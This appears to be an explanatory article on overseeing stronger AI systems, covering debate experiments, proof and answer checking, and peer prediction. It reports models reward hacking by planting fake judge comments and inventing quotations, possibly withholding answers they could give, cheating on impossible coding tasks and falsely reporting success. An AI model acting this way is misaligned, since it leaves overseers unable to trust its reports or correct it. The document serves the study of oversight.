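The theorems rest on assumptions about the systems and the judge that may not hold in practice. Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy after a debate was only 74.4%.

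In this test the judge lacked information, and the programs could not lie about a pixel. Several later experiments were similar. Michael and colleagues (2023) used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate led to better judgments than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as a debater. Khan and colleagues (2024) did get good results with language models as debaters, again with a hidden text.

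A 2024 study led by Kenton tested debate in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see all the evidence, and found a smaller advantage over a single adviser than when the judge couldn't see the text being debated. Debaters can help a judge who can't see the text just by quoting the right passage, but when the judge has all the evidence, they have to help the judge reason about it. That is closer to what an engineer needs from a debate about a program.

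*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth. It recorded models' opinions on subjective questions and found that the models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. This is encouraging if a model's beliefs are accurate, but the questions had no known correct answers, so the experiment could not show that true claims win debates.

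*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks with visible evidence, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. The table shows how the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, changed when a critic took part.

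| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. Where debate helped, it mainly made the judge better at rejecting wrong answers, which the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

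Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to succeed. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just noting them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. In those pairings, judges checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

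Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The theory depends on many rounds that narrow the dispute, so these experiments support using a critic more than they support the full theory.

Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four methods of supervising a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

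### Training on debates

A model can also learn from debates by being rewarded for winning them, but it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the model earned a reward for convincing the judge that its solution was correct. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

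Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge increasingly accepted wrong answers, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

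The difference between the peaks is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more because someone without the correct answers could not tell when to stop training. In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training on debates still led it to solve the problems correctly, since that was a better way to win. A system that hides its own aims would be a harder test than one told to give wrong answers.

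In early trials without a word limit, the critic's criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. Longer messages also persuaded people more in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply helped in that case.

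Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training on debates would by default teach models to exploit the judge. In a similar study they cite, by Wells and colleagues (2026), the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges might accept a false claim that fits what they already think, even after hearing a good refutation. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly.

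*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

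The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison is somewhat biased toward debate, because the researchers told the adviser which statement to defend, and it was sometimes the false one. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the adviser defend its own answer. The groups were also small, and the percentages match 53 of 92 people after a debate and 39 of 80 after questioning an adviser. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence, but more than 40% of that group still chose the false statement after the debate.

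The results support the suggestion to use several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Language models were less reliable judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that change. When Claude Sonnet 4's instructions included a false belief about the topic, debate made it slightly more likely to choose the false statement. Replacing human judges with cheaper models is tempting because the protocols require many judgments, but it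 can remove the benefit of debate.

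## Why the difficulty of checking is hard to know in advance

Researchers disagree about how often checking an answer takes less work than producing it, partly because they have different kinds of checking in mind.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who proposed the cryptographic box and later helped develop debate, argues that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and engineering. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known experiments is easier than inventing it. A buyer who can run tests on a new chip can tell whether it works without knowing how to design one.

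Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave everyday examples of checking being easier than doing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could not build. Leike hoped the same is true of AI alignment research, so that people could delegate it to AI and judge the results. But Leike mentioned exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

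John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to this view with a counterexample about programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is easy: a program can print the number 1 and stop. But Turing proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. For instance, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard rules of arithmetic, and stops when it finds one, halts only if those rules are inconsistent.

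Christiano answered that a user does not have to settle such cases. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets this one can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but they can ask for a taller one and accept a 12-inch pile at a glance.

This works if the other party is trying to help. Wentworth was mainly concerned about an adversary, which would look for a program that seems certain to halt but does not. The danger is greatest when a claim covers every possible input, such as "this payments program never loses a record", because the adversary needs only one exception.

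Christiano accepted that finding a hidden flaw can be extremely hard, because an attacker can put all its effort into one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But confirming a flaw someone else has found is usually easy. If a critic says the program loses any payment with reference 7316, the engineer can run it with that reference to check. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out.

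Others in the discussion objected that confirming reported flaws does not show whether any remain. An engineer who has fixed fifty reported bugs still doesn't know whether there are more. They also doubted that people would notice if some flaws were hard to confirm, because nobody could easily show a clear example. Christiano replied that software offers an independent test, since anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Researchers could also look for flaws that take an expert one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm.

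Wentworth also objected that in much expert work the hardest part is knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could maintain it. Nobody would report hard-to-maintain code as a flaw unless they knew that maintenance mattered.

Christiano's argument is strongest for claims that one example can refute, provided a capable critic is looking for the example and wants to report it. It is weaker when the critic cannot find the flaw either, as with the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in debates. It is often unclear which case applies to a particular task until someone has tried to check it.

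### Why the question alone does not settle it

Formal proofs should be the easiest case, because a program can check them line by line. But there is no way to calculate from a statement how long its proof might be.

To see why, suppose that some program could calculate, for every length *n*, a number f(*n*) such that every provable statement of *n* characters has a proof of at most f(*n*) characters. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable:

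1. Count the statement's characters and calculate f(*n*).
2. List every string of at most f(*n*) characters. The list may be enormous, but it is finite.
3. Run the proof checker on each string.
4. If one of them is a proof, the statement is provable. If none is, the statement is not provable, because any proof would have been on the list.

This method can be applied to statements of the form "program P halts". If P halts, a proof exists, because a record of its complete run can serve as one. If P never halts, no proof exists, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The method would therefore decide which programs halt, which Turing showed to be impossible. So no program can calculate such a function f.

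Some provable statements have no proof within even a very generous length limit, such as 2^(2ⁿ) characters for a statement of n characters. That formula would allow a 10-character statement a proof of 2¹⁰²⁴ characters. Real proofs also vary greatly in length. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Claude's Lean proof of it takes 13 million lines.

Some families of statements do have a known limit on proof length. A claim about 100 on/off settings can always be settled by checking every combination, but there are about 10³⁰ of them, too many to check in practice. An engineer can also refuse to read proofs of more than a million lines, which limits the work of checking without weakening soundness. But if no proof arrives, the claim may be false, its shortest proof may be too long, or the system may be withholding a proof.

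Complexity theory mostly classifies problems by their hardest cases. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of on/off settings meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three settings, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". It is among the hardest problems in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. But if every condition on the list includes "A is on", switching A on meets them all, however long the list is. So an engineer who knows that a question is a case of 3SAT still knows little about how hard that question is.

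The work of checking also depends on which answer the untrusted system chooses to give. Suppose a user asks for a 270-digit number that is the product of exactly two primes. The system can multiply two 135-digit primes and return the result. A computer can confirm the answer almost instantly if the system includes the primes, but without them it might need a computation as large as the one that factored RSA-896. Similarly, a 20-line program and a 20,000-line program may both sort payments correctly, but the longer one would take more work to check.

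The engineer can reject the longer program and ask for a simpler one, as Christiano suggests, but a hostile system could supply a program that only looks easy to check. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under a cryptographic assumption that some systems could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the system.

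### How to read a refusal

When a system gives no answer, its users have to judge whether it could have given one. Suppose an engineer asks 120 questions and expects the system to be able to answer half of them. It gives no answer to the 60 it cannot answer, and it also withholds 20% of the answers it could give, or 12 of the other 60. The engineer gets 72 refusals in total, so the chance that the system could have answered a question it refused is 12/72, or 1/6.

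In general, if *p* is the chance that the system can answer and *w* is the chance that it withholds an answer it has, then

P(could have answered, given silence) = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

| Share of available answers withheld (*w*) | Hard question (*p* = 10%) | Even odds (*p* = 50%) | Easy question (*p* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
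| All | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the system withholds every answer it could give, the engineer learns nothing from a refusal, so each figure in the bottom row equals the engineer's original estimate. If it withholds 20% of them, a refusal is almost certainly honest when the question is hard, but probably deliberate when the question is easy.

The engineer therefore needs to know how hard the question is for the system. For this reason, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats comparison with other systems as only a partial remedy.

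First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, offers some evidence on such predictions. It tests AI systems on research problems that the contributors have solved but not yet published. For the second round, in June 2026, contributors described the difficulty of their problems before seeing any of the graded results. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report how four AI systems then did:

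| Problem | Work it took the contributors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Three systems gave acceptable solutions |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for an earlier version | Three systems gave acceptable solutions |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | No system made substantial progress |
| 5. Random processes | Four to five weeks | One system solved it with a new approach |

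The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to how easy it would be for the systems, and what the systems had read probably mattered more. The three systems that solved problem 2 adapted the contributor's published proof of the earlier version. For problem 1, a referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain papers well could have solved it in a few hours. Someone who does not know what a system has learned cannot easily tell which questions are easy for it.

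*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, performed in the third round, in October 2026. Siege declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. According to First Proof (2026), each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the five that Siege declined were within reach of current AI.

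The scoring rules gave Siege an innocent reason not to answer. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, a refusal scored 0, and the organisers had introduced negative scores to favour refusals over wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Nothing suggests that Siege was withholding solutions, but its scores would look the same if it had been.

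Systems can also fail to answer through error or accident. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 theoretical physics problems, once with web access and once without. GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible when it had no web access, but solved both when it could search the web. Claude Opus 5.5 solved another problem without web access, but with it repeatedly reached its output length limit and gave no valid answer.

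### Assuming an easy case or detecting a hard one

Users often cannot judge beforehand how difficult a question is, so it matters what a protocol does when they misjudge it. Some protocols give users a false sense of security, while others reject the answer.

Leike's plan for supervising AI depends on users judging difficulty correctly. People evaluate level-one tasks by themselves, level-two tasks with an AI assistant they trained on level-one tasks, and so on. For example, someone who could never find every bug in a large program can still confirm the ones an assistant points out. If confirming a bug requires a complicated test, the person may need another assistant to check the test, which would put the task at a higher level than it first seemed.

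Leike worried that the system might judge the levels better than its supervisors could. A system in training for level three could recognise that a task was level four and that nobody could check its work. Leike did not know how to determine a task's level, and called this problem a core open part of the plan.

The protocol of Chen and colleagues for robust computations has the same weakness. Users must estimate beforehand how many black-box answers could change without changing the result, because this determines how many to check. Suppose the company wants to know whether at least half of its 10,000 complaints are justified. It expects a wide margin, so it settles on sixty random checks. A trained reviewer would uphold 4,995 complaints, but the prover marks five more as justified and claims that the answer is "yes". Sixty random checks miss all five about 97% of the time, and nothing in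 the exchange shows the company that its estimate was wrong.

The debate protocol of Li and colleagues would detect this problem, because the critic rejects any argument whose sensitivity ρ is too high. A proposer that claims 5,000 complaints are justified leaves no room for error, so it loses before anyone reads a complaint. If it claims 7,000, it has to make about 2,000 false claims, and random checks will soon find one.

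A mistaken guess about the margin now reduces completeness instead of soundness. If the reviewer would in fact have upheld 5,000 complaints, the critic rejects the argument even though the claim is true. Limiting the length of formal proofs has a similar effect, because the checker rejects a proof that is too long instead of accepting it after an incomplete check.

For a simple count, Chen and colleagues' protocol could use the same safeguard by requiring the prover to show the margin in its recorded answers. Showing the margin is harder when each question depends on earlier answers, because working out how many answers would have to change to alter the result could take as much work as the computation itself.

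Both protocols assume that when a person looks at one complaint, or one step of an argument, they judge it correctly, so neither protocol detects a difficult question at this lowest level.

### Proofs that experts struggled to check

Mathematicians have misjudged how hard a proof is to check even when nobody was trying to deceive them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

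The proof of the Kepler conjecture was even harder to check. Thomas Hales announced it in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer calculation. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started a formal proof, which eventually took about 20 work-years, far more than anyone would plan for when submitting a paper.

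Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers of the first First Proof test, in February 2026, found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. They had reason to expect easy grading, because the test covered what *First Proof* (2026) calls the "most well-specified stage" of mathematical research and they already had proofs of at most five pages. But having a short proof of a statement is little help in checking a long proof that works differently.

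The company that produced a solution could also misjudge it. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its solution to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The systems made mistakes that referees don't expect from people. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, some systems buried a crucial error deep in a tedious calculation, or cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that nobody who understood all the words would make such mistakes. Referees often save time by assuming that an author who handles difficult ideas well has got the simple steps right, which is unsafe with these systems.

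AI checkers had trouble too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined a solution by Google's system Aletheia that contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first. The solution also left out a condition that the field takes for granted. An AI checker could easily report the missing condition as the error and overlook the real one. To test whether their checker could find the real error, the researchers removed the second proof and stated the condition. A user who didn't already know where the error was could not have prepared the proof this way.

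For the second round, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees, who met for two days to grade 39 solutions, with at least two referees reading each. The referees often found that a solution gave the routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to problem 3 relied on a false lemma attributed to the literature, and the referees had to construct a counterexample. The length of such a proof is a misleading guide to the work of checking it, because the shortest passages can take the longest to check.

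Some correct solutions were also so clumsy that, according to Moskowitz, a mathematician needed hours to understand them. Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking solutions to be one of the round's main findings.

By the third round, checking a proof cost much more than producing one. GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36, or $3.60 each, and solved seven. $3.60 would pay for at most a few minutes of an expert's time, and each solution again needed at least two referees. Without the referees, a user would have had no reliable way to tell which seven of the ten proofs were right. Checking may still take much less skill and thought than finding a proof, as Christiano argues.

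### When the answer key is wrong

Most of this work is unnecessary when a problem has a single numerical answer, because a program can compare the system's answer with the expected one. Chandra and colleagues chose their physics problems for this reason, asking experts for ones whose answers were easy to verify, hard to guess and not yet published. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

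GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have answered several questions incorrectly. When the researchers rechecked these questions and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to these questions were all found to be correct, which raised its score with web access to 49 out of 50. Two other questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer.

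Comparing two numbers is easy, but the result is only as reliable as the expected answer. If a developer had used the original answers to train a model, the training would have penalised correct responses wherever those answers were wrong.

A disagreement with the AI gives the experts a reason to look again, but an error they share with it would probably go unnoticed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Other physics tests have had faulty grading too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in the field's leading benchmarks.

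### Problems that turned out easier than theorists thought

Theorists have also overestimated how hard some problems are. For decades they relied on hypotheses about how fast certain standard problems can be solved, and in October 2026 three of the best-known hypotheses turned out to be false.

One of these problems is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 11, for example, −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook algorithm takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and according to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2. Another hypothesis concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

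In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both hypotheses by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. They simplified and strengthened an algorithm that Claude discovered, and Claude also checked the main results in Lean. The hypotheses ruled out any such improvement, although this one is tiny in practice. For a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*^1.9992, before counting the new algorithm's extra overhead.

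The evidence for the hypotheses had seemed good. Many researchers had tried to find faster algorithms, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Theorists had also proved that a faster algorithm for certain other problems would give a faster one for 3SUM or for shortest paths, and they took this as evidence that all these problems were hard. Once Claude found a fast algorithm for one of those other problems, the proofs gave faster algorithms for both 3SUM and shortest paths. The many reasons to believe the hypotheses had looked separate, but they depended on the same few assumptions.

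Soon afterwards, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different fast algorithm for 3SUM. It relies on simple subtraction tricks, and the whole solution takes about five pages. People had failed to find a short solution for decades, and that failure was weak evidence about what a stronger system could find.

The third hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns 3SAT. Trying every combination of *n* settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis allowed for faster algorithms, but only ones whose exponent still grows in proportion to *n*, such as 2^(0.1*n*). As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm whose running time is at most

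2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

where O hides a constant factor. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Brunner and colleagues show that most conclusions theorists had drawn from the stronger assumption need only small changes. They return to an older, weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of *n* below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms don't contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but nobody has proved it.

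The refutation also has no effect on any 3SAT problem that people could write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before algorithms of this type beat the best earlier ones. Using a simplified model of their running time, it finds no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

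## Judging work that no available test settles

The payments engineer has some questions that no proof or calculation could answer, such as whether other programmers will find the new program easy to maintain, and whether the tests so far justify trusting the AI that wrote it. People can give opinions on these questions, but nothing available at the time shows whether those opinions are right.

### Tasks on which human judgment errs

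*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can recognise a bus in one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgment of them is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers can reduce the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share.

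The main example is a plan to have AI do most of the research on making the next, more capable AI safe. Researchers would combine the results into an estimate of the chance that the new AI is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They have to judge how it would behave in real use from indirect evidence, such as whether it lies in tests, because they cannot safely put it where it could do serious harm.

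Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious ones but only 20 of the subtle ones. If training eliminates every mistake they catch, 80 of the remaining 90 are subtle. The work has fewer errors than before, but most of those left are the kind reviewers tend to miss.

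AI also makes mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, it might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the AI being examined. It may also use arguments that nobody can follow, or produce more work than reviewers have time to read.

Scientists have often corrected errors of judgment through later experiments. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, they may discover the error only after the AI has done serious harm.

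Some of these problems already appear in coding, where people can usually catch them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. In similar tests, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

People can place too much confidence in several studies taken together, even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

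Suppose the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any study, a safe AI passes every study, and an unsafe one passes each study half the time. If ten studies are independent, an unsafe AI passes all of them with probability 1/1,024, so ten passes reduce the chance that the AI is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the AI cannot tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, an unsafe AI behaves well in every test. The probability that an unsafe AI passes all ten studies is then

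0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the AI is unsafe after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%. The table compares this with studies that each rest on a different doubtful assumption.

| Studies passed | Chance the AI is unsafe if no assumption is in doubt | If each study has its own 10% doubt | If all studies share one 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 9.2% |
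| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 9.1% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk. One study that does not depend on the shared assumption would reduce it from 9.2% to 4.8%. Real cases are harder because researchers may not know which assumptions their studies share. The studies may also come from copies of one AI, with the same training and blind spots.

Splitting the question into smaller ones, as in debate, does not remove the problem because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. They suggest asking an AI to replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative results. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from those results, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People would have less to read, but a high score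 would not show that the original conclusions were right.

### Starting with work that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he argues that much of this research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. They can check a large part of it with experiments and formal proofs. AI could safely do much of that work, and the results could help people evaluate the remaining, more conceptual part.

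Researchers could ask one AI to hide errors in a set of papers and measure how many errors reviewers find with help from another AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind. Because the researchers know where the errors are, they can compare review methods and use the best one on papers whose errors nobody knows.

Carlsmith also considers the argument that if human researchers could eventually solve the alignment problem by themselves, they must be able to recognise a solution. But when people evaluate a colleague's work, they also know something about the colleague, such as whether the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they need to examine its work more closely.

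Carlsmith's approach can show which review methods work on known errors, but not that they work equally well on errors nobody has thought of planting. Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments involve judgment. An AI that tests another AI for bad behaviour must decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Carlsmith accepts that the plan becomes harder if the AI doing the research may be scheming.

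### Paying for informative answers

Some methods use agreement between several systems instead of a known answer. The simplest would reward a system whenever its answer matches another's, but this encourages every system to give the most popular answer. Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards an answer for the information it gives about other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models:

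1. Two models, a source and a target, answer the same question.
2. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's answer.
3. The expert sees the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The models take turns as source and target. Suppose two models judge whether programs are easy to maintain. Each thinks half of the programs are, and their opinions match on 80% of them. The source scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 if the answers match and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 if they don't. If the target is honest, an honest source averages 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28, while a source that reports the opposite of its opinion averages about −0.92.

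Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since neither reviewer can gain by lying if the other is honest. But it is not the only one. If both reviewers always report the opposite of what they think, their answers still match 80% of the time, and each still earns 0.28. If both always answer "easy", an expert that takes this into account can predict the answer anyway, so they earn nothing. But an expert that still assumes honest answers would give them 0.68 every time.

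Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty if everyone, including the expert, has the same beliefs about how the answers are related. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of models and experts are large and representative. Neither theorem rules out collusion.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that they had trained to give deceptive answers. Further training on peer prediction scores restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, small models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu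 and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and lowers the source's score more.

Across topics within a subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. The method was weakest in some of the subjects that depend more on judgment, which is discouraging for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

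The method can also reward deception. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher when two or three copies were deceptive, and honest answers scored higher when only one was. A smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three copies were deceptive.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist Dražen Prelec published a version that needs no expert, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the following form of the payment rule for someone who gives answer *k*:

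score = log(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j log(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of people who gave answer *j*, y_j is this person's prediction of that share, and ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Telling the truth raises a reviewer's expected score because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. Suppose that either 80% or 20% of reviewers find a program hard to maintain, with equal probability beforehand. A reviewer who finds it hard takes this as evidence for the 80% case and predicts that 68% will say "hard", while one who finds it easy predicts 32%. In the 80% case, the geometric mean of the predictions for "hard" is 58%, below the true 80%, so the first term gives "hard" a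 score of log₂(0.80/0.58), or about 0.45, and "easy" a score of −0.90.

A reviewer who finds the program hard thinks the first case is 80% likely. An honest answer therefore has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.18, compared with −0.63 for a lie. In a large group, one reviewer's answer barely affects the second term.

As with peer prediction, everyone in the group could report the opposite of what they think and get the same scores as if they had reported honestly. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts with certainty that the others will too, everyone scores zero. A model may still get stuck in this state during training, because the method that Mytsyk and colleagues used makes no changes when all the rewards are equal.

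Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt its user's opinion. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one model and treated them as if each came from a different person. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers.

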